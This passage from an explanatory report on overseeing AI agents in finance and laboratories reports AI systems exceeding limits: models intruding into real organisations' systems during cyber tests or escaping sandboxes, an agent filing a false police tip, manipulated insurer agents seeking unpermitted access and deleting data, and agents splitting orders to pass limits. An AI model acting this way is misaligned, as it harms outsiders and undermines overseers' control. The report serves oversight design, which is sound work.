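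That rule treated heavy trading as a sign of plenty of willing buyers. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts at first and then started selling too. They also traded contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and so made the algorithm sell faster. The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., or about 45 a second, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade publication's account of the official findings.

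At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned, and prices stabilised and started to rise. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause led to the recovery by giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders.

The timing fits this explanation, but CME Group had an interest in showing that its safeguard worked. Nobody can know what would have happened without the pause, and prices had fallen so far that buyers might have returned anyway. It seems clear that the recovery didn't depend on removing the original seller, because the algorithm kept selling until 2:51 while prices rose. The pause covered only these contracts. At about 2:45 a separate shortage of buyers developed in individual shares, and some trades went through at absurd prices.

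A five-second pause is too short for a person to investigate an algorithm. If the pause helped, it did so by interrupting a cycle in which sales led to more sales, allowing other participants to stabilize the market. Similar pauses are therefore promising for trading agents that react to one another. They are less suitable for chemical plants, because a reaction already under way continues during the pause.

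The fund manager's algorithm followed its instructions. A person watching could have confirmed at every moment that it was selling 9% of the trading volume, but would have needed to look at the price to see the danger. An AI agent's overseer may miss a danger in the same way if the screen shows whether the agent is following its instructions but not the effects of its actions.

### A rescue that may not have been one

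The water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, attracted great interest because official reports rarely describe successful interventions. On 5 February 2021, an operator saw the mouse pointer move on a screen and the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, rise from about 100 parts per million to 11,100. Water plants use small amounts of lye to control acidity, but large amounts are dangerous. The operator immediately changed the setting back.

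CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility* attributed the change to unidentified intruders and reported that staff had corrected it before the plant's software raised an alarm. A person seemed to have protected the public faster than a machine could. Even on that account, human oversight was imperfect. CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* reported that an employee noticed a remote login at about 8 that morning, more than five hours before the change, but thought nothing of it because colleagues often used remote access.

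Two years later the former city manager, Al Braithwaite, said there had been no hack. In Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023), he calls the episode a "non-event" that staff resolved in two minutes, and says the FBI concluded that the employee praised for catching the change had probably caused it. The FBI itself said only that it had not been able to confirm a targeted intrusion, according to Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023). The county sheriff's office said its investigation was still open.

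WaterISAC, through which water utilities share security information, had raised the possibility of human error early on. It suggested that someone might have meant to change 100 to 110 or 111 but forgotten to delete the last two zeros. Typing 111 in front of those zeros would give exactly 11,100.

The two versions have different implications for oversight. To catch an intruder's change, an operator has to recognise a problem they did not expect. People who mistype a number already know what they meant to enter, so their own slip is easier to spot than an agent's error. The case is therefore weak evidence that operators can catch bad commands, although for two years American officials often cited it as a reason to spend more on water system security.

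In both versions, the plant had a large margin of safety. WaterISAC's *Malicious Actor Compromises U.S. Water Treatment Plant, Changes Chemical Level* quotes the sheriff's estimate that the water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach the distribution system, so even an inattentive operator might have had a day to notice. The sheriff also said that a second chemical check would have caught the problem, according to PBS's *Hack exposes vulnerability of cash-strapped U.S. water plants*. CISA also recommends physical limits, such as a pump or chemical tank too small to deliver a dangerous dose, which would work no matter who or what sent the command.

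### AI agents that reached real systems

Incidents with AI agents in 2026 involved a different kind of delay, in detecting the problem rather than in reacting to a warning. In the main cases, overseers learned what had happened only when they went back through old records.

AI companies test whether their models can break into computer systems by letting them attack practice networks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet during three such tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing transcripts, the written records of what its models had done.

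This failure came from a lack of oversight, but a person watching a test would have expected to see attacks and had little reason to stop one, because Anthropic relied on isolation to make the tests harmless. An action that was acceptable on a practice network was a serious intrusion on a real one, and a network setting outside the model determined which one it reached. A live approval screen would have helped only if it had shown that the target was real.

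The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its released products. This is normal in tests meant to find out what models can do, but it makes the incidents a poor guide to how often a released agent would behave this way.

Reviewing the records was also difficult. Anthropic used AI agents to search 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude might have had internet access. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the search missed a fourth incident, which the company disclosed on 9 September. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more incidents.

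A person who spent one minute on each of the 141,000 transcripts would need 2,350 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Reviewing the records in the wider search at the same pace would take about 4,000 years. Companies that keep records on this scale have to rely mainly on software to review them, and Anthropic's software had already missed one of the four incidents the company now knows about. The wider search found no further cases, which is encouraging, but nobody knows how many it could have missed. A company could get a better idea by planting known incidents among the records, as it might plant errors to test a human overseer.

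Because Anthropic was also investigating itself, it agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The agreement gave METR access for an initial eight weeks to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

Other developers have had similar problems. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and *The Indian Express* in September. One company's carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain these incidents, but the disclosures don't show how often tests fail this way, because the companies haven't published comparable figures for the tests that went as planned.

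This kind of harm can occur even when no barrier fails. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model called Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet, where it took a series of unauthorised actions. The institute knew that the model could reach real systems. The decision to give an agent such broad access may be the last point at which a person can reliably limit what it does.

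The longest delay was in a case that caused little apparent damage. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, another of Anthropic's models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect this and tell the police, who complained about the delay, Fortune reported. The tip had been marked as spam, but if an investigator had taken it seriously, two months would have been long enough to waste much work or direct suspicion at an innocent person.

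The Citigroup trader took about ten minutes to notice an error involving billions of dollars, and that was partly luck. But the error was bound to show up in the bank's own accounts. A false tip or an intrusion into someone else's computers doesn't appear in the accounts of the company whose agent was responsible. The people affected may not know that an agent was involved or whom to tell. Companies are therefore likely to discover harm to outsiders later than harm to themselves, unless they search for it.

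The false tip also shows a limit to what can be learned from the older accidents. Knight's servers repeated one fault millions of times, and Citigroup's order was thousands of times too large, so a cap on quantity would have caught either within moments. But an agent can do harm by sending a single message of ordinary length to a public website. To stop that message, a company would have to keep the agent off outside websites or have someone read each message before the agent sends it.

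## Rules and safeguards for agents that trade and pay

Regulators have dealt with the risks of older trading algorithms mainly by requiring automatic limits and a way to shut the software down, and those rules apply to an AI agent's orders in much the same way. The rules for payments are less settled because, until recently, a person decided on each payment or set up a fixed schedule. Regulators are still working out how a customer can safely authorize an agent to pay.

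### What agents do with money now

Many financial firms are adopting agents, but few seem to let them move money alone. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* cites a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research centre, in which 52% of financial-sector respondents were adopting agents, with 29% running pilots and 23% further along. These figures cover adoption in general, so they don't show how many of the agents can place orders or make payments.

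In her speech *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that agents on trading desks mostly do lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. High-frequency traders do use AI to trade, but the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, says the trading industry's early adoption has mainly involved older machine learning. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also finds that banks are cautious about using AI for core financial decisions.

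Banks have adopted agents faster in their back offices. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that JPMorgan was using agents for back-office work and that NatWest was testing them on customers' complaints. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reported that JPMorgan also planned to introduce agents that run for hours at a time, but that its chief analytics officer said security concerns made longer-running agents unready for corporate use.

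The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the American broker Robinhood have introduced tools that let retail customers' own agents trade. In shopping and payments, Breeden says, people have mainly used agents for recommendations and completed the purchase themselves. Technology companies, merchants and payment system operators are now trying to automate that last step.

Retail use deserves attention out of proportion to its size. A trading desk has a risk department that sets limits and a team that watches for breaches. Customers who connect an agent to a brokerage account have to do both jobs themselves, probably with their attention on something else, so most of the protection has to come from the broker.

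### Limits that work before a person can

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach the market. It applies to brokers that trade directly on a securities exchange or give customers access to one. A broker's controls must block orders that would take a customer over a preset credit limit, or the broker over a preset capital limit. They must also reject orders that look wrong because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker generally has to keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer can't switch them off to let an agent work faster.

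The rule doesn't mention AI, but it still applies to AI agents' orders. A $10 million order counts against the same limit whether a trader, a fixed algorithm or a language model placed it. But the broker sets the limit, and a very high one provides little protection. The rule also covers only securities, which leaves out much of the cryptocurrency market.

The European Union regulates the trading firm as well. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, an investment firm that trades by algorithm must set maximum values and volumes for its orders, limit how many messages it sends, and monitor its trading in real time. It must also have a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. The firm must know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one faulty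 algorithm without stopping everything.

EU law defines algorithmic trading broadly enough to cover agents. The definition includes any trading in which a computer decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human intervention. However, the duty to build a kill switch applies to investment firms, not to a private customer who runs an agent at home.

One EU requirement uses human judgement particularly well. If an algorithm repeats the same strategy more than a set number of times, the system must disable itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on. That person only has to decide whether trading can safely resume, and can take an hour to do so because the system has stopped trading. Knight Capital's staff, by contrast, had to diagnose a fault while the servers kept trading.

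Exchanges provide the last automatic safeguard. American exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%, unless it is already late in the trading day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Shares in most large companies also can't trade more than about 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If a share's quoted price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes.

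### One faulty order

An invented example shows what each of these safeguards can catch. A small American investment fund tells its agent to buy $200,000 of shares in a large company. The shares cost $50 each, so the agent should order 4,000. Instead, it mistakes the dollar amount for the number of shares and orders 200,000, worth $10 million.

The fund could have set a limit in the agent's own software but didn't, so the order goes to the broker, whose controls reject any single order above $2 million. The rejection takes a fraction of a second, and if the agent doesn't try again, the mistake costs nothing.

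An older algorithm would probably stop or keep sending the same order. An agent can read the rejection message and look for another way to finish its task. Suppose it splits the purchase into ten orders of $1 million, each small enough to pass. The broker's duplicate check might catch them, depending on how the broker defines a duplicate. If it doesn't, the fund's overall credit limit of $5 million blocks the last five orders, but the fund still ends up with 25 times as many shares as it wanted.

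If the broker also has a kill switch and someone uses it after two of the orders have gone through, the fund is left with $2 million of shares instead of $5 million, because the switch cancels only unfilled orders and can't reverse completed trades.

The exchange's safeguards probably do nothing, because buying $5 million of a large company's shares is unlikely to move the price by 5%. The fund has to pay for the shares on the next business day. It can resell them, but if the price has fallen 2% by then, it loses $100,000, compared with the $4,000 it would have lost on the purchase it intended.

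The safeguards become less sensitive as the order moves away from the fund. The fund knows it wanted $200,000 of shares, but the broker knows only what the fund can afford, and the exchange sees only the price. A tight limit set by the fund is therefore the cheapest protection, and it works best if the agent can't change it.

None of these limits would catch an agent that bought $200,000 of shares when the manager had told it to sell them, because the size is normal, the price is right and the fund can afford the purchase. A person who remembered the instruction would have a fair chance of noticing the mistake. This suggests having software check quantities and people check whether the action matches what they wanted, at least for trades that can wait half a minute.

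### Payment limits and second signatures

The Asian Banker reports that the FSB's June 2026 consultation recommends human approval or dual authorisation (approval by two people) above a threshold value for agents that make payments, especially with customers' money. The consultation also recommends restricting these agents' access to payment systems and recording every transaction they make.

A threshold for single payments has the same weakness as the broker's limit on single orders. If a company requires approval above $10,000, an agent could make twelve payments of $9,500 in a day, a total of $114,000, without anyone reviewing them. This could happen even if the agent isn't trying to avoid the threshold, for example if it receives twelve fraudulent invoices of ordinary size and pays them. A company should therefore also cap the daily total and the amount that can go to any new payee.

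Dual authorisation helps more when the two approvers make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 40% of bad payments, about the failure rate in Yan's experiment. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 16%. If they missed exactly the same payments, the pair would still miss 40%. The true figure is probably somewhere between, because both see the same plausible invoice. A company could bring it closer to 16% by giving the approvers different jobs, such as having one check the invoice and the other telephone the supplier.

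### Regulators no longer expect a person to approve everything

Breeden told the Sintra forum that relying on a human in the loop for all of an agent's actions is "unlikely to be realistic". She noted that existing rules weren't written with autonomous agents in mind and that more sophisticated governance and accountability arrangements might be necessary. Reuters treated her remarks as a potential change of policy. Phoebe Seers wrote in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* that the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient. The headline goes further than the speech, which raised the possibility of new rules but didn't propose any.

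The FSB reached a similar view of human approval. The Asian Banker's account of the June consultation describes six models of oversight. In the most hands-on model, a person approves each decision. For agents, the FSB favours "human-in-command", in which people set limits on what an agent may do but don't review each decision. As agents multiply, it expects firms to use other AI systems to watch them and alert a person when an agent's behaviour drifts. One reason is that an agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them. A person would need 40 minutes to check 300 steps at 8 seconds each, the average in Yan's experiment.

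One of the FSB's case studies shows how people can still make the important decisions. A large international bank monitors more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. Its agent proposes new detection rules, and a team of analysts reviews and approves each one before the bank uses it. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by more than 20% from the first half of one financial year to the first half of the next, although the agent was only one contributor.

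This arrangement makes human approval practical because there are far fewer rules than transactions. Each mistake can do more harm, since a bad rule could block thousands of legitimate payments. But the analysts can first test a proposed rule on past transactions and count how many honest customers it would have stopped, while an employee looking at a single unfamiliar payment has no comparable test.

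Anthropic's classifier blocked many more of the dangerous commands than human testers did, which gives some support to having AI monitor AI. But those commands were easy to recognise as dangerous. A monitor might do much worse on a plausible payment to the wrong account, particularly if it runs on the same model as the agent and makes the same mistakes.

The FSB published its final report on 15 October. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the report kept the 12 practices and added material on agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. In one case study, a life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. The insurer found these problems before deploying its agents, which is a good argument for requiring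 such tests, whatever oversight a firm plans to have afterwards.

The FCA, one of the two British regulators that fined Citigroup, published its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* on 24 November 2026. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) summarises them. A firm remains responsible for an AI system even if another company supplied it. The firm should understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and which controls will manage those risks in real time and under stress. Firms should also prepare for customers who use agents to deal with them. They will need to find out whether they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has agreed to and what the agent may do.

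The FCA's guidance for consumers describes approving individual transactions and setting limits in advance as alternative ways to authorise an agent, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). A few days later the regulator outlined good and poor practice and called for clear limits on agents, as O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*. Limits seem the better choice for routine purchases, because few people will keep reading repeated requests to approve grocery orders. For a loan or a large investment, which a customer might make once in several years, individual approval takes little effort and the customer is likely to read the request carefully.

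### Which of these texts bind anyone

The FSB's practices are voluntary. When it announced the consultation, the FSB said that it did not intend to set an international standard (FSB, 2026). It also said that the practices were not developed to address the recent risks from the most advanced AI models, although some would help. This gap is significant because those models are the most likely to find a way around a weak control.

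The FCA's expectations explain how it will apply binding laws. They don't create new rules, and the FCA has said that it doesn't plan to introduce extra regulations for AI. A company that makes payments, arranges credit or gives financial advice through an agent may need the FCA's authorisation, and it can't avoid this by calling itself a technology provider, as Stan (2026) explains in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*. A product that only gives information may need authorisation later if its developer adds a button that moves money.

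| Text | Does it bind? | What it means for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| US Rule 15c3-5 | Yes, for brokers with access to securities markets | The broker must check the agent's orders automatically before they reach the market |
| EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 | Yes, for investment firms that trade by algorithm | The firm needs order limits, live monitoring and a kill switch |
| UK authorisation rules and the Consumer Duty | Yes, for firms that provide regulated services | The firm may need a licence and must avoid foreseeable harm to customers |
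| FCA's November 2026 expectations | Only through the existing rules they explain | Firms should know what their agents, and their customers' agents, may do |
| FSB's 12 practices | No | Firms can choose the practices that fit their size and risks |
| Breeden's speech | No | The Bank of England may want new rules |

None of these texts bans agents from trading or paying directly. The binding trading rules are the most specific. They set out what a broker's or investment firm's software must be able to stop, and an inspector can test whether it does. In the newer texts on agents, the standard is mostly effective, appropriate or proportionate oversight, which is much harder to test. A regulator could make oversight easier to test by requiring firms to measure how many planted errors their overseers catch.

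The Bank of England and the FCA disagree less than they may seem to about the need for new rules. Existing rules deal well with an agent that sends too large an order through a regulated broker, but less well with the issues Breeden raised, such as how a user can safely consent to many future payments at once, who should pay when one is wrong, and how to contain a problem that involves many firms. The UK Treasury plans a consultation on how payment rules should adapt to agents, and the FCA plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms and technology companies.

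### Controlling agents through the payment system

Regulators can't inspect every agent, but they can apply rules at the limited number of banks, card networks and digital wallets that most agents must use to spend money. A bank could give an agent credentials separate from the customer's, with a spending limit. It could also hold the agent's first payment to a new payee. The company receiving the money could refuse it, and the FCA has asked firms to consider whether to accept payments that an agent orders or that come from a wallet an agent controls.

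Controls on an agent's permissions are easy to reverse. A bank that suspects an agent has gone wrong can suspend its credentials in seconds and restore them after a telephone call, while the customer keeps using the account in person. A payment may be irreversible, so it makes sense to apply the control to the agent's permissions. The FSB recommends that firms grant, change or withdraw these permissions in real time according to the agent's behaviour.

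Agents could get around such controls in several ways. A customer who finds the agent's limits annoying may give it their ordinary password, which makes the agent's payments look like the customer's own. An agent may also hold cryptocurrency in a wallet that no bank runs, or persuade or pay a person to make the purchase. Banks could detect some of this from unusual payment patterns, but the best way to discourage password sharing is to make the official route convenient, for example by letting customers give an agent a $200 monthly allowance in a minute.

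Breeden also warns that AI companies and payment systems are each developing their own protocols, which could create "walled gardens". If only one company's agents worked with a popular payment network, a safety control would also be a way to exclude competitors. Payment controls also do not prevent harm that an agent can cause without spending money, such as the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police.

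### An agent that manages a bank's cash

Researchers have tested an agent on a more demanding financial job than shopping. Banks pay one another throughout the day through large-value payment systems, and each has to decide which payments to send now and which to delay. Suppose a bank has $10 million available and $2 million of routine payments waiting, and may have to make an urgent $10 million payment before more money arrives. Sending the routine payments first could leave it unable to make the urgent one, but waiting could delay its customers' payments unnecessarily.

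In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested one of ChatGPT's reasoning models on cash-management decisions. Their written prompts described a bank's position in different scenarios, including sudden cash shortages and payments with competing priorities. The model had no special training for the task, but its recommendations closely matched careful human practice. It recommended keeping a reserve when an urgent payment might arrive, making the most pressing payments first when cash was short, and balancing the cost of delay against the cost of holding cash.

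Aldasoro and Desai conclude that banks could automate routine cash management with general-purpose models. Their results support letting an agent advise a bank's cash manager, but the case for direct control is weaker. The model responded to short, clear descriptions that contained the relevant facts, while a real payment desk has thousands of payments, late or missing data and perhaps an attacker trying to make a payment look urgent. A bank could test an agent under those conditions without risking money by having it make recommendations alongside the staff for several months and comparing them with the staff's decisions.

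Even an agent that passed this test could cause trouble if every bank used one. Suppose bank A owes bank B $10 million, B owes bank C $10 million and C owes A $10 million. Each has $10 million in reserve. If A pays B, B can pay C and C can pay A, which settles all three debts and leaves each bank with its reserve. But if each agent prudently waits for money to arrive before sending any, nobody pays. A cash manager who reviewed any one of these decisions to wait would probably approve it.

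### When many agents act alike

If trading agents at many firms respond to news in the same way, they may all sell at once and drive prices down, which gives them another reason to sell. Breeden warned that this could amplify volatility when markets are already under stress. The FSB is also concerned that reliance on a few AI models and suppliers could push firms towards the same behaviour in a downturn.

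A little arithmetic shows why the danger is hard to see in any single trade. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 10% chance of selling $1 million of shares on a given day. On average 100 of them sell, for a total of $100 million. How far the number of sellers typically strays from 100 depends on how similar the agents are. If *N* is the number of agents, *p* the chance that each one sells and *ρ* the correlation between any two agents' decisions, the standard deviation is:

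√(*Np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*))

If the agents decide independently, *ρ* is zero and the standard deviation is about 9.5 sellers. A day with 300 sellers would be 21 standard deviations above the average, which is practically impossible. With a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 95, and a day with 300 sellers is only about two standard deviations above the average. A market that could easily absorb $100 million of sales would then have to absorb $300 million fairly often, even though each agent still sells one day in ten, in the same amount.

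An overseer who approves trades one at a time can't detect this. The order is within the firm's limits and may well be right for the firm, since selling early in a crash is better than selling late. The broker's checks can't detect it either, because each broker sees only its own customers.

Human approval might still help by accident, because people take different amounts of time to respond. This would spread the sales over minutes or hours and give buyers time to appear. Some people would also refuse to approve a sale. But people also read the same news and panic together, and markets crashed long before trading was automated. If the delay is what helps, a regulator could achieve it more reliably by slowing the agents down than by relying on thousands of tired people to approve sales.

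Nobody yet knows how similarly trading agents would behave. Firms that use the same model may give it different data and instructions, and different models may react alike because they learned from much the same text. The Bank of England is studying this with the BIS and Germany's central bank in Project Logos, where they observe language-model agents in a simulated market to find out which design features lead to herding. The Bank had already rejected a parliamentary committee's charge of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). A simulation can estimate how similarly agents designed by researchers behave, but to estimate this for the agents firms use, regulators would have to obtain those agents or have firms run them through the same scenarios and report what they did.

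Breeden suggested several responses. One is to build public aims, such as stable markets, into the agents' goals. This would be hard to keep up voluntarily, because a fund whose agent held back while others sold would lose money for its clients. Another response is a safeguard like a circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

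Existing circuit breakers offer some protection against sudden price falls, and the five-second pause during the flash crash may have helped to end it. They respond to prices, so they work whether or not anyone knows what caused the fall. But they stop everyone from trading, including a pension fund that needs cash and buyers who might have steadied the market. Traders who expect a halt may also rush to sell before it begins.

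A switch that stopped only AI agents would avoid some of this, but exchanges would need to know which orders came from agents. JPMorgan Chase, responding to the FSB's consultation, supported giving agents individual identifiers and keeping records of who or what approved, configured or supervised them. The EU already requires firms to trace each order to an algorithm. It would be a modest change to also require them to mark which algorithms are language-model agents, and perhaps which model each one runs on. Knowing the model would let a regulator see that 300 apparently separate sellers were all relying on the same one, which no overseer at any one firm could discover.

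## Rules and safeguards for agents that run laboratory experiments

Laboratories usually have more time than trading desks to check an agent's work, because most experiments can wait until a scientist has reviewed the plan. But the checking is harder, because the safety of an experiment depends on the materials, how they interact and what someone intends to do with the result, while a broker's software only has to compare an order with a few numbers.

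### From a design to a result

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that carries out experiments ordered remotely through software. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston and gave it the task of making a protein more cheaply. The protein glows green, which makes it easy to measure, and the method uses the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a cycle with five stages:

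1. GPT-5 designed a batch of plastic plates, each with 384 tiny wells, and specified what went into every well.
2. Ordinary software checked each design against fixed rules on layout, available ingredients and permitted volumes. The researchers had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as they needed, because some failed this check.
3. Other software turned the valid designs into instructions for the instruments. Ginkgo's staff had written all the underlying procedures, so GPT-5 could choose the mixtures but not invent a new way of using the machines.
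4. Robotic arms moved the plates between instruments that dispensed the liquids, kept the mixtures warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow. People prepared the ingredients and loaded and unloaded them.
5. The results went back to GPT-5, which wrote notes on them and designed the next batch.

Software also chose which valid designs to run, either at random or by a score, so a scientist didn't have to approve each plate. The technicians who loaded the ingredients could have refused, but a technician in that role knows little about what the agent plans to do with them.

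People did more when something went wrong. In the first round, wells with identical contents gave very different results. Ginkgo's staff traced part of the problem to ingredients that were hard to dispense accurately or that came out of solution, and changed how they prepared those ingredients. This kind of work can take place at any hour in laboratories where robots and AI run experiments around the clock, such as those described in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026).

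### What the demonstrations achieved

Coscientist, an early laboratory agent from 2023, combined GPT-4 with tools for searching the literature, running code and operating laboratory equipment. Zhu and Cai report that its developers tested it on six tasks, one of which was to improve a common type of chemical reaction, and described its work as semi-autonomous.

The Ginkgo project was much larger. In six rounds over six months, the laboratory ran 480 plates containing 29,527 different mixtures. The best mixture produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best result other researchers had published. It also made 27% more protein per litre.

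It is hard to know how much of this gain came from GPT-5. After the third round, Ginkgo's staff changed the DNA they used and improved the bacterial extract. At about the same time, they gave the model internet access, data analysis tools and the paper that described the previous record. Results improved sharply in the next round, but nobody can separate the effects of these changes. The project had no comparison group, such as scientists or a conventional optimisation program using the same robots. The $698 figure came from the other researchers' paper, not from a side-by-side test. The project is good evidence that an agent can keep a long series of experiments going, but weaker evidence that it does this better than the alternatives.

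Several newer systems do more to check their own conclusions. In October 2026 Google described an agent that designs molecules and tests them with a liquid-handling robot. According to *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), a report from a Chinese science newspaper, the agent at one point appeared to have found a better molecule, but comparison samples showed that the molecule didn't recognise its target. The agent changed its design rules, and the next round went better. Google still calls the system a research prototype, and scientists review its designs and supervise the robot.

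*AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden added language models to a robot scientist called Eve, which now identifies questions about brewer's yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the results. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Arai, 2026) describes agents that check one another's work on a physics experiment. Their first measurement agreed with their prediction, but repeated reference readings showed that the signal was drifting. The agents treated the result as inconclusive and changed the measurement without lowering the standard it had to meet.

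A person who wanted the experiment to succeed might have been less careful. But these cases are all developers' examples of checks that worked, so they don't show how often agents accept false results. Automated laboratories have made this kind of mistake. Zhu and Cai note that in January 2026 the researchers behind A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials, corrected their published claims about how new the materials were and how well the synthesis had worked.

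### Two bad plates out of 480

Smith and colleagues found basic design errors in two plates after the robots had run them. In one, GPT-5 tried to override the required volume of a standard ingredient to fit in more of the others, and the wells received more liquid than the specification allowed. The researchers added a rule to prevent this. In the other, GPT-5 made a unit conversion error, so every well received only two kinds of sugar and could not make any protein.

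An error rate of 0.4% is low, and the only loss was two plates. The true rate may be higher, because not every mistake is as easy to recognise as a well containing only sugar. A well with ten times too much of one ingredient might just look like a bad recipe.

A scientist who had to approve the designs would probably have noticed the sugar-only plate if the screen had listed the missing ingredients as well as those present. Software is better than a scientist at adding up volumes, and it did so after the first mistake. Reviewing all 480 plates would also have been manageable, since at ten minutes each it would have taken 80 hours, or two working weeks spread over six months. Spending two minutes on each of the 29,527 mixtures would have taken about 980 hours, which is nearly all of one person's working time for those six months.

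Google's system keeps a digital copy of the laboratory bench that records the position of the robotic arm, the liquid in each well and the supply of pipette tips. It sends an instruction to the robot only after using this copy to confirm that the instruction won't cause a collision, draw up air instead of liquid or use the wrong container. A scientist would find most of these errors very hard to spot by reading a list of instructions. But the check can miss errors if the digital copy is wrong, as it would be after a spill that no sensor detects.

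### Accidents, harmful requests and agents that exceed their authority

Accidents are the easiest of these risks for an approving scientist to recognise, provided they are visible in the plan. An experienced chemist may see at once that two ingredients shouldn't be in the same container, but can't tell from a plan that a sensor is badly calibrated or that a sample will foam.

If a user asks for something harmful, sign-off may provide no protection, because the user may also be the person who signs. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, such an overseer has the knowledge and the power to stop the experiment but not the intention. The check has to come from someone independent of the user, such as the laboratory's biosafety officer or the company that supplies the materials. AI developers provide another check by training models to refuse dangerous requests and by monitoring their use. According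 to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

An agent can also exceed its authority while doing a legitimate job. GPT-5's attempt to override a required volume was a harmless example. To recognise a more serious case, the approver has to know both what the agent is asking to do and what it was allowed to do. For example, a request to use an incubator looks normal unless the screen also shows that another team has reserved it.

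A series of ordinary steps is harder to judge than any of these. Suppose an agent needs freezer space. On Monday it asks to move some old tubes to a spare freezer, and one scientist agrees. On Wednesday it asks to defrost the spare freezer, which the maintenance schedule lists as empty, and another scientist agrees. The tubes are ruined, although each approval was reasonable. Some reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment also missed chains like this, even with the most informative screens.

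Zhu and Cai explain why the two obvious ways to organise approval are both inadequate. Someone who approves only the overall plan can't catch a wrong quantity in one instruction, while someone who approves hundreds of individual instructions may miss the one that matters. Someone who wanted to conceal a harmful project could also divide the work so that no approver saw enough to be suspicious. In that case, records that investigators can connect across laboratories and suppliers are more useful than another approval.

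### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Much biological research depends on synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from specialised companies or make on a benchtop machine. Screening an order means comparing its sequence with those linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and checking who the customer is. Screening began voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to software that private organisations developed for DNA companies in the mid-2000s. Later guidance from the US health department, published by its preparedness office ASPR, recommended that makers of benchtop machines also check sequences and customers.

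On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy that will require anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, those suppliers must send orders above a minimum length to a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years.

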